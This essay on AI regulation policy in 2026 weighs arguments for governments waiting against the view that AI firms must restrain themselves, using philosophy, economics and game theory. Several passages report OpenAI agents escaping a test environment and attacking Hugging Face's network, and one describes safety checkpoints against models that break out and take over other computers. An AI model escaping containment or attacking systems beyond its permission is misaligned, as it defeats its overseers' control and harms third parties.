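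A tenant asks her landlord to replace an old boiler, and he refuses. He might say that boilers are not his job under the lease. He might accept the job but say that it can wait until winter. He might point to the yearly inspection and the gas alarm and say that he has already made the boiler safe. Or he might say that replacing it now would do harm, because the work would release asbestos. People who want governments to wait on AI make the same four claims:

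- The state has no duty, because preventing an AI catastrophe is not its job or because there is no serious risk to prevent.
- The state has a duty, but it is not yet due.
- The state already meets its duty without a new statute, through liability law, existing agencies and technical standards.
- The state has a duty to refrain, because a law would do more harm than good.

Hardly anyone argues at length that the state has no duty to act on AI risk. Calling the danger a hoax implies this, but that position depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A libertarian who said the state should leave technology alone whatever the risk would go further than Robert Nozick, who wrote the best-known defence of a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick gave that state the task of protecting people from force and let it prohibit very risky activities, as long as the people it stopped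 received compensation.

### Acting early and acting late

The first argument for waiting is that governments don't yet know enough about AI to regulate it well. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to control. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Speaker Johnson was worried about acting in ignorance when he urged Congress to resist an emergency moratorium because "It's got to be done right" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

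China has some experience with regulating early. On November 25, 2022, its internet regulator issued rules requiring "deep synthesis" services to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*, the technology has since spread so widely that the rules' relevance is in doubt.

But the dilemma is just as much a warning against waiting, which Collingridge did not recommend. He advised choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2023) concludes that the question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them, rather than whether to. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, thinks that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, its workings are opaque and its failures can spread from one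 system to another.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to doubt that regulators would know enough even if they waited. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can collect it in time to use it. An official in Washington cannot know what a hospital in Ohio would learn by trying a new model on its night shift. If a rule forbids the trial, nobody finds out whether the rule was a mistake. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) likewise warns that overly strong rules reduce experimentation in a field where firms already invest too little.

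Hayek's point is strongest against rules about how people may use AI and weaker against rules on catastrophic risk, because a handful of firms, rather than millions of people, hold most of the facts relevant to that risk, and a law can require those firms to disclose them. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances and recognised that market prices do not deal with harms such as factory smoke, which fall on people other than the factory's owner.

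Economists have a more exact way to compare acting now with waiting, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out in 1974. Suppose that a dam would be worth $10 million to a town. The valley it would flood has an even chance of being worth nothing or $16 million, because a rare plant there may yield a drug. The valley is worth $8 million on average, so building looks right. But if a year's study would settle the question, the town can wait and build only if the plant turns out to be useless. Waiting is then worth:

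(½ × $10 million) + (½ × $16 million) = $13 million

The extra $3 million is the option value of waiting, which exists because the town can build later but cannot bring the plant back. Waiting is the better choice if a year without the dam costs less than $3 million.

Both sides argue that the other's mistake would be hard to reverse. People who want governments to wait say that statutes are hard to repeal, because the firms and agencies that benefit from a rule will defend it. People who want a law now reply that nobody can recall an AI model once its files are on the internet, or undo an extinction. Their argument is stronger, because governments do sometimes reverse restrictive laws. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions.

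Waiting keeps options open only if the government learns something in the meantime and can still act afterwards. The case for keeping options open therefore supports laws that give the government information and a working way to stop a dangerous project. It supports a permanent ban less, because a ban also closes off a choice. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Such a law would preserve more options than no law.

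### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most developed case against strict preventive control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly. After a new AI method is invented, firms must build products from it, and people and organisations must change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. If AI follows the same course, its large effects will take decades, and governments will have time to respond to harms as they appear.

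Narayanan and Kapoor compare two strategies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They expect this to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. It would also leave society with few other defences if someone stole a model. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and absorb harm from any source. For instance, companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help stop a bioterrorist whether or not he had used a chatbot.

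Resilience requires governments to do a lot. Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are "no regret" policies, meaning they would help however AI develops. They include early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for developers, and several of these need a law. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), describes governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. It adds that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides support. On their own view, then, Congress is already late in passing the less intrusive laws.

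They set a higher bar for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A licence for every frontier model would do at least the first two.

*Lab vs. Life* (2025) points out that their forecast assumes AI progress depends on slow lessons from real use. Self-driving cars have needed some twenty years of such lessons, whereas the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. If AI research turns out to be more like chess, AI could become far more capable before ordinary businesses have adopted it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepted a version of this condition, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there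 is a break with the past, such as AI systems repeatedly building better successors.

The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), argues that no such break is close. He estimates that the process by which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

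Events in 2026 support the claim that adoption is slow more than the claim that governments have time. A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* noted that OpenAI had released solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, while his own bank still lacked a chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July, as Kahn (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that rules should apply earlier in a model's development because testing around deployment has several weaknesses.

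### Liability, existing agencies and voluntary standards

President Trump says that existing authorities give the government adequate tools. He is partly right, since laws against hacking and fraud apply to AI firms without mentioning AI. Officials can evidently also act against AI risks without a new AI statute. Dagens PS's *AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's models for security reasons a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public. But firms cannot tell in advance from a discretionary power what they must do, and such a power protects nobody if officials think the danger is imaginary.

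Liability law makes a firm that carelessly injures people compensate them. It should appeal to anyone who agrees with Hayek, because it gives firms a reason to be careful without an official having to specify how. But it works poorly for catastrophes. After human extinction nobody would be left to sue, and even after a smaller disaster a firm can't pay out more than it owns. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit on payment, which he called the judgment-proof problem. If a firm worth $500 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can lose only a twentieth of that amount, so it has far too little reason to prevent the damage.

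The administration relies mostly on voluntary standards. At a meeting on December 3, companies that had signed the September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet those deadlines, they will have outside auditors well before Illinois begins to require them in 2028. That would be real progress, but a signatory that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. Outsiders also need to be able to check the results. As of September, the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

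### The claim that a law would do harm

Speaker Johnson has warned that regulation could "smother American innovation," TheWrap reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming offers one way to estimate the cost. It found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite it to show how lightly people used the technology. If AI makes those hours about a quarter more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%, which is roughly $38 billion to $263 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

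A law that delayed a gain of that size by one year would cost Americans about that much. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the law would be worth the cost if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.006 to 0.04 percentage points. The cost could be much higher, since people use AI far more now and the estimate leaves out medical advances. But a law aimed at new frontier models would let people keep using the ones they have.

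American leaders most often object to regulation by citing competition with China. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," and Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Their argument assumes that the first country to build much more capable AI would gain a lasting advantage, that American rules would slow American firms enough to lose them the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the rules would have reduced.

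Each assumption is open to challenge. The Mint columnist thinks a leading lab's advantage would last only a month or two, and notes that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones. Many rules would slow firms very little. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without "in any way harming our ability to stay ahead." China has also kept close to the frontier while imposing its own rules, although those deal mainly with content.

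The race argument is also hard to reconcile with dismissing the danger. Winning the race can decide the balance of power only if AI becomes extraordinarily powerful, and losing control of such a system would be a disaster for the winner too. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI is exceptional but still opposes slowing down, arguing that the West must keep up its defences and control the technology's direction. That position is more consistent than calling the risk a hoax, but it is weak because winning the race does not make an uncontrolled system safe.

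Early rules may also entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups cannot. For example, in the week after Europe began enforcing its data protection law in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15%, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, according to the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg.

Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, finds that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting that story. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the firms' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts without ties to the firms are just as concerned. His reply deals with motives, but a rule can favour large firms even if everyone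 who supports it is sincere. A better answer is to exempt small firms. The three state laws exempt them from the heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme would apply only above very large revenue and spending thresholds, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), though the Act's critics worry that a regulator could later lower those thresholds.

### What remains of the private duty

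A default duty arises only when someone else has a duty that is due and unmet. If any of the four claims is true, this condition fails, and the state's task has not passed to citizens and employees. Firms also have a duty not to endanger others, which is harder to argue against because it does not depend on the state's failure.

| If governments may wait because... | Does the state's task pass to citizens and employees? | Must firms still limit the danger they create? |
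|---|---|---|
| there is no serious risk | No | Hardly, since there is little to limit |
| prevention is not the state's job | No | Yes |
| the duty is not yet due | Not yet | Yes |
| other measures already meet the duty | No, if the measures work | Yes, because the measures rely on it |
| slowing down would let China win | Not the task of slowing AI down | Yes, but slowing down has the same drawback |
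| officials know too little, or rules would entrench large firms | Possibly, if private people can do better | Yes |

The argument for private responsibility fails entirely only if there is no serious risk. If governments need not act yet, citizens have no reason to take over the state's work, but they can still press it to prepare. If a law would do harm because officials know too little, it becomes more important for firms, which know more, to restrain themselves.

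Several leading opponents of a law want the firms to restrain themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Johnson said they "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because a voluntary slowdown by every leading American firm would lose as much ground as a moratorium. Johnson could answer that firms can speed up again as soon as a rival gets close, whereas Congress would first have to repeal a law.

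### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious test of the case for waiting. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and Hugging Face recorded 17,000 attacks on its network in a very short time. Even so, when its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents in August, he stopped short of supporting the kill-switch bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. In September he said existing cyber laws were probably sufficient, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*.

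OpenAI changed its position more. In 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be a grave mistake. In September 2026, after several incidents involving its agents, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). This did not reverse Altman's earlier position, since mandatory requirements need not include prior approval.

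Senator Ted Cruz, who led a 2025 Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks." The incidents do not fully explain that bill, because Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while." The bill would also block states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, which Cruz already wanted to do. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) predicted that senators would introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

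The president and his advisers changed less. In October the administration gave a new task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and one of the task force's aims was to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

Scholars who were sceptical of strict control mostly remained so. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) concluded in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the attack was leading regulators towards the wrong fixes. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from early evidence in two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, a list of their main essays.

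Mowshowitz, who favours regulation, complained in July that opponents of AI laws had not changed their minds even about a bill that he thought would not affect open models. By autumn, he wrote in *AI #189* (2026) that he saw a "preference cascade" towards AI safety, in which people voice a concern once they see others doing so. He also described a campaign of personal attacks meant to stop the cascade.

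The midterm elections may have hurried House Republicans more than the attack did, since waiting would now let Democrats write the law. In November, Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's summer bill before January 3, when the new Democratic majority takes over, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

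## The view that AI firms must restrain themselves without a law

AI firms are training new models now, whatever happens to the bills in Congress. Many philosophers of business think a firm must limit the danger it creates even if no law requires it to. The classic argument against this view, now more than fifty years old, includes an answer to people who think a problem is too urgent to leave to politicians.

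### Profit within the rules

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued in his essay "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" that a company's executives work for its owners. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires, when this does not serve the company, is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him to do either.

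Friedman expected readers to object that some problems cannot wait for a slow political process. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically. An AI executive who slows development because Congress won't require it seems to fit that description.

But Friedman told firms to seek profit within "the rules of the game", and he counted "ethical custom" among those rules, so a firm may not do everything the law allows. One long-standing custom forbids risking strangers' lives for money. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he also accepted that governments may correct "neighborhood effects", such as pollution, which fall on people outside a transaction. Where the government has not corrected them, there is less reason to believe that seeking profit serves the public.

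His point about taxation also supports restraint. A firm that trains a dangerous model makes the public bear a risk they did not vote for, for its shareholders' benefit. Shareholders also cannot always claim that restraint surprised them. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

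### Risk without consent

People may normally take serious risks with their own lives but not with the lives of others who have not agreed. Taken literally, this rule would forbid driving, because drivers do not get consent from the pedestrians they put at risk. In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable version, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because pedestrians also benefit from roads, speed limits reduce the danger, and insurance compensates the injured.

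Frontier AI meets part of Hansson's condition. Its benefits could reach almost everyone, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But American law has no equivalent of the speed limit for AI, and no insurer could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. On Hansson's view, a firm in this position should reduce the risk to a level that people could reasonably accept, or hold back until rules make the risk fair.

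The heads of the firms find it especially hard to answer this argument, because they believe the danger is real. Altman told Fortune that it is "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, and Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported. Other experts think such figures are far too high, but it is wrong for people who believe their work could kill others to take that risk for gain, even if others think the work is safe.

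### Profiting from a gap in the law

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath asks less of firms in his market failures approach, collected in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Businesses treat one another in ways that would be unkind elsewhere, such as by taking a rival's customers. Heath thinks this is acceptable, as tackling is in football, because the contest produces something worth having, which in markets is an efficient use of resources.

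Markets produce this result only when prices reflect all the costs and buyers know what they are buying. Good law is meant to secure these conditions, but legislators are slow and no statute covers every case. Heath argues that a firm may compete hard for profit but may not profit from the market failures that remain. If a chemical plant saves money by dumping waste in a way that an ideal regulator would forbid, that profit does not come from serving customers better. The same is true of an AI firm that saves money by skipping a safety test, if the people who bear the extra risk are not its customers.

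Heath's approach answers Friedman while accepting his premise that firms should seek profit. It requires only that they earn it in the way that justifies markets. It is less helpful for deciding how much restraint AI firms owe, because someone must first work out what a good law would require. It also faces the problem that economists call the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that correcting one market failure while others remain can make the outcome worse. For example, if the cleanest plant on a river closes and its customers move to the dirtiest, the river becomes more polluted.

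### Responsibility without the state

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. The principles give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. The official commentary adds that companies' responsibility "exists independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations and goes beyond obeying national law.

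Under the principles, a company must find out what harm its work could do, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work and tell the public. If it cannot do everything at once, it should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible, and human extinction is both. The principles are not legally binding. They also set no acceptable level of risk, so two firms could follow the same steps in good faith and reach opposite decisions about a model.

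The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo think firms also have a political role. In papers of 2007 and 2011, they observed that multinational companies already do work people expect of governments, such as setting labour and environmental standards. One of their examples is the Forest Stewardship Council, in which timber companies and environmental groups agree on rules for logging. Scherer and Palazzo conclude that firms should accept this role and carry it out in open discussion with the people affected.

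Anthropic and its rivals wrote safety frameworks for themselves before California required large developers to publish them. Amodei gives a reason for this order in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. When Anthropic tried to list safety requirements in advance, it often found that most of the work went into requirements that mattered little, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its own framework much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, but it can weaken the framework just as easily.

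### Helping to make the law

A firm's duty not to exploit a missing law leaves open whether it must also help create one. In "Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?" (2009), the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argued that multinational companies in countries without decent institutions must promote them, and he based this on the duty not to harm rather than on charity. Without courts or inspectors, a company can easily injure people without learning of it, and those people have nowhere to seek redress, so helping to build these institutions is part of operating safely.

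Hsieh's reasoning depends on whether institutions can control a particular danger. It therefore extends to the United States, which he was not writing about, because the country has plenty of courts and inspectors but no official with a power designed to stop a dangerous AI project. On his view, AI firms should support creating such a power as a condition of doing their work.

The case for self-restraint is even stronger when a firm has lobbied against regulation. A restaurant owner who persuaded the town to abolish hygiene inspections can't excuse a dirty kitchen by saying that no inspector complained. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risk, saying that such rules should come from the federal government, and the governor vetoed it. A company may honestly oppose a bad bill, and Amodei had mixed feelings about this one. But a firm that helps to defeat a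 state law on the ground that Congress should act has a special reason to press Congress for a law and, until one passes, to behave roughly as the law it wants would require. Heath reaches a similar conclusion, since he holds that firms may not oppose rules that correct market failures.

### What Anthropic does alone and what it wants from others

Amodei's essays of 2026 are the fullest attempt by the head of an AI firm to say which duties belong to companies and which to governments. In June he proposed a law modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

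The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, so it would cover Claude models that the state definitions may miss.

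In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that firms must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He published a second part on November 30.

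| | Anthropic does alone | Depends on rivals | Amodei asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Puts money behind its proposals for a law | Nothing specific | Compulsory outside testing; power to block a model's release |
| September | Admits outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Make evaluators compulsory; permit safety talks between rivals; negotiate with China |
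| November | Delays training its next model by at least six weeks; waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Nothing new | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days; power to block training as well as release |

According to Financial Express, the evaluators can publicly report important findings, although Anthropic may remove legally protected or commercially sensitive information. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) treats this commitment as credible because it costs money and limits the managers' freedom, whereas the other two steps of the September plan would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access has since fallen somewhat short of the promise.

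The shared standards would work as checkpoints. For instance, if a model became able to escape common security measures, its developer would have to show through tests and audits that the model was unlikely to break out and take over other computers. With China, Amodei would start with a ban on particular uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. He would then seek common testing, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and a broad slowdown, which is the least likely of these steps.

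In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." He wants a law that binds every firm, because one that ignores the rules could endanger everybody. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Heath asks what a good law would require. For Anthropic, the answer is unusually exact, because Amodei has written down the law he wants. He thinks every frontier developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, but Anthropic waits 14 days. If safety requires the longer period, Anthropic waits at least 46 days too few and needs an excuse. The obvious excuse is that its rivals would not wait.

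### How the rivals replied

The heads of the other leading firms answered the September essay on the day it appeared. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work. Only Altman promised to act, writing that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

OpenAI had already shown that a firm can slow down by itself. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its training, slowed its wider development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established". On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's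 president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### "If we stop, someone worse will go ahead"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue it more zealously. AI firms often defend their work as George might defend taking the job. Amodei writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

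Suppose two equal firms are developing the same technology, and each excuses itself from slowing down by saying it would lose customers to the other. The excuse works if a firm would be slowing down alone, but not if both would slow down, because then neither would lose customers to the other.

| | A's profit | B's profit | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | $10 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
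| Only A slows down | $4 billion | $16 billion | 9% |
| Only B slows down | $16 billion | $4 billion | 9% |
| Both slow down | $10 billion | $10 billion | 4% |

Whatever B does, A earns $6 billion more by continuing. It gets $16 billion rather than $10 billion if B slows down, and $10 billion rather than $4 billion if B doesn't. The same is true of B. If both care only about profit, both continue, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% even though they would earn just as much by slowing down together.

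This does not justify A in continuing, because slowing down alone would still cut the risk by one percentage point. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a cut of that size is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans, more than a thousand times A's lost profit. B would pick up that profit, so most of A's loss is not a loss to society. In this example, the harm to A and the benefit to its rival would be a good excuse for not slowing down only if the slowdown cut the risk by less than about one in 100,000.

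The excuse is much better if slowing down alone does nothing or makes matters worse. Suppose A is the more careful firm and handing the lead to B would raise the chance of catastrophe to 11%. A then has a strong reason to stay in the race while it looks for a way to get B to slow down too. But A is a poor judge of whether it is the more careful firm. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI partly because they worried about Google, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted a firm more focused on safety. Each new company gave the others one more rival to cite as a reason not to slow down. The commentator Liron Shapira said that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

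Some philosophers would reject the excuse even where a firm that slows down alone achieves nothing. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he made no difference. Derek Parfit discussed this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. His principle explains why both firms in the table are at fault if they continue. It doesn't settle what a firm should do if its rival will continue regardless. A firm that withdraws at great cost without making anyone safer has not obviously done better than one that stays and works for a joint slowdown.

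### Conditional promises

Besides racing or slowing down alone, a firm can promise to slow down if its rivals do. Such a promise can change a rival's incentives. If B will slow down only as long as A does, and can see what A is doing, A can no longer gain $6 billion by racing, because B would soon race too. A earns $10 billion either way, so it is choosing only between a 4% and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

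If two firms each promise to slow down once the other has started, neither starts, and both can say with a clear conscience that they were willing. A promise that depends on every competitor is also very easy to escape. If ten rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to join, the chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The most reckless firm can release all the others by refusing. Tech Trenches criticized an earlier Anthropic pledge for this reason, because it applied only if every rival did the same, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

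A conditional promise is therefore defensible if its condition is realistic and others can tell when it has been met. The promise should name a date or an event that starts the slowdown, and depend only on the rivals whose refusal would defeat the purpose. The firm should also work to bring the condition about, and immediately take the steps that don't depend on anyone else. By these standards, Anthropic's evaluators are a good start, because rivals cannot rely on one another's promises unless someone can check them. The November delay removed the condition about rivals, but it is harder to check because nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

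China makes the conditions harder to meet. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of an AI race between two players, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth and how bad losing control would be: both players pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

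Conditional promises are most useful where both sides want to pause and mainly fear cheating. They do nothing about a laggard that wants to sprint. In the model, the laggard stops wanting to sprint when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. This finding counts against Amodei's emphasis on export controls, though a larger lead would still give American firms more time to be careful.

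The Chinese threat also excuses less than firms sometimes suggest. It may justify keeping a lead of several months, but it does not follow that OpenAI and Anthropic must race each other at full speed within that lead. The threat also does not excuse a firm from measures that hardly slow it down, such as securing its test environments or giving evaluators access.

### To whom firms are accountable

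If firms must act where the state has not, they acquire considerable power. The philosophers Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty raised this objection to Scherer and Palazzo in "Accountable to Whom?" (2018). They distinguished functionaries, who carry out tasks and answer to the public for how they do it, from supervising authorities, who set the tasks and hold others to account. A bus company is a functionary if it runs the routes that a council has chosen, but it becomes a supervising authority if it sits on the council. Hussain and Moriarty argued that Scherer and Palazzo had made companies supervising authorities. A firm's managers answer to its owners, and the people affected by the firm's decisions cannot remove those managers. Hussain and Moriarty would therefore keep companies out of policymaking and leave it to groups that represent the people affected.

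Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to Amodei. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Bank supervisors have desks inside banks because the government requires it, and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. Those paid as much as the company's engineers depend on its money, and those paid a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which gives Accenture a reason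 not to upset Anthropic.

A firm can reply that limiting its own conduct is different from governing. It needs no public authority to delay a product, test it for longer or withhold it, so Hussain and Moriarty's objection does not undermine most of the case for self-restraint. The objection does apply fully to the shared limits in the second step of Amodei's September plan, if the companies set them among themselves. They would then be deciding how fast a technology develops for everyone, including people who would accept more risk in return for earlier cures.

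When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because of the cyberattacks it might enable, the firm limited its own product but also chose which organisations could use a powerful tool first. It could not avoid making a decision for the public, since releasing the model to everyone would also have been one. When a firm must decide either way, its lack of authority is a reason to choose an option that can be reversed, explain the decision and hand it to a public body once one is able to make it. That lack of authority does not justify preferring the more dangerous option.

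Amodei accepts much of this. In June he wrote that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies, and he pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. The trust checks the managers, but the public does not choose the trustees. His proposed law would do more to answer Hussain and Moriarty, because it would make Anthropic a functionary that follows rules set by someone else.

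### Antitrust law

American law allows a firm to slow AI development on its own but may forbid rivals from agreeing to do so together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat some kinds as illegal without that weighing, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could fall into the second group, in which case the safety rationale would probably not make it lawful.

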